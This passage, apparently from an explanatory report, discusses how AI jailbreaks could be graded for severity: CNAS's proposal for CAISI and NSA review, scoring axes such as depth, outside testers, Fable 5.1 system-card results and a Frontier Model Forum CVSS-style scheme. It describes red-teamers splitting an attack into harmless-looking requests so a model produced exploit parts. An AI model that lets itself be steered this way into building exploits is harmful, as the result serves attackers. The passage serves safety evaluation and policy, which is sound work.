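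The rule against lowering a level stops a company from revising down an embarrassing total, but not from giving low scores in the first place. Software companies already have this freedom, and Microsoft produced both of the conflicting severity ratings for SearchLeak. There are still good reasons for developers to take part in scoring, because they hold the logs and can run the model without its safeguards.

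CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and grade the severity. Testing variants would help show whether the technique in Amazon's report could also unlock more dangerous abilities, which the report left open.

The think tank's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three overlap with Anthropic's. The main addition is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works only on single messages or also in long conversations and tasks the model carries out by itself. This could matter a lot in cybersecurity, where an attack usually takes many steps.

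The government has its own interests. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and the NSA was reportedly seeking controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. CNAS would also let the two agencies authorise public disclosure, so an independent finder might have to wait for officials as well as the developer.

Outside testers have less at stake in the result. FAR.AI, which published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, already compares models by what it costs to break them, but it grades a model's safeguards as a whole, not individual reports. The UK AI Security Institute has the skills to grade both, but it depends on developers for early access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute did not test Fable 5.1 before release.

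Capability gain would be the easiest part of a severity score for outsiders to check, because they need only give the same task to weaker models and compare the answers. Anthropic helped by naming the eight models it had tried, but anyone repeating the comparison would also need the code from Amazon's report.

### Use and proposals by late 2026

By September Anthropic was using the four axes to assess its own models. The Fable 5.1 system card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5. Critical is the highest of the five levels, so someone may still have found a jailbreak rated high or medium.

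The tests behind this result show how hard some cases are to grade. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one of them to be permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into harmless-looking requests without telling the model what they were for. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied crucial parts.

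Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much alone, which would mean little or no capability gain. It reported a test of this for Amazon's finding but not for the four exploits, and it does not give any of the 11 cases a CJS level. An outside assessor could reasonably ask for both the test results and the levels.

The wider industry took up the idea in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A shared scale would make it easier to compare ratings between companies, but the companies proposing it also make many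 of the models it would grade.
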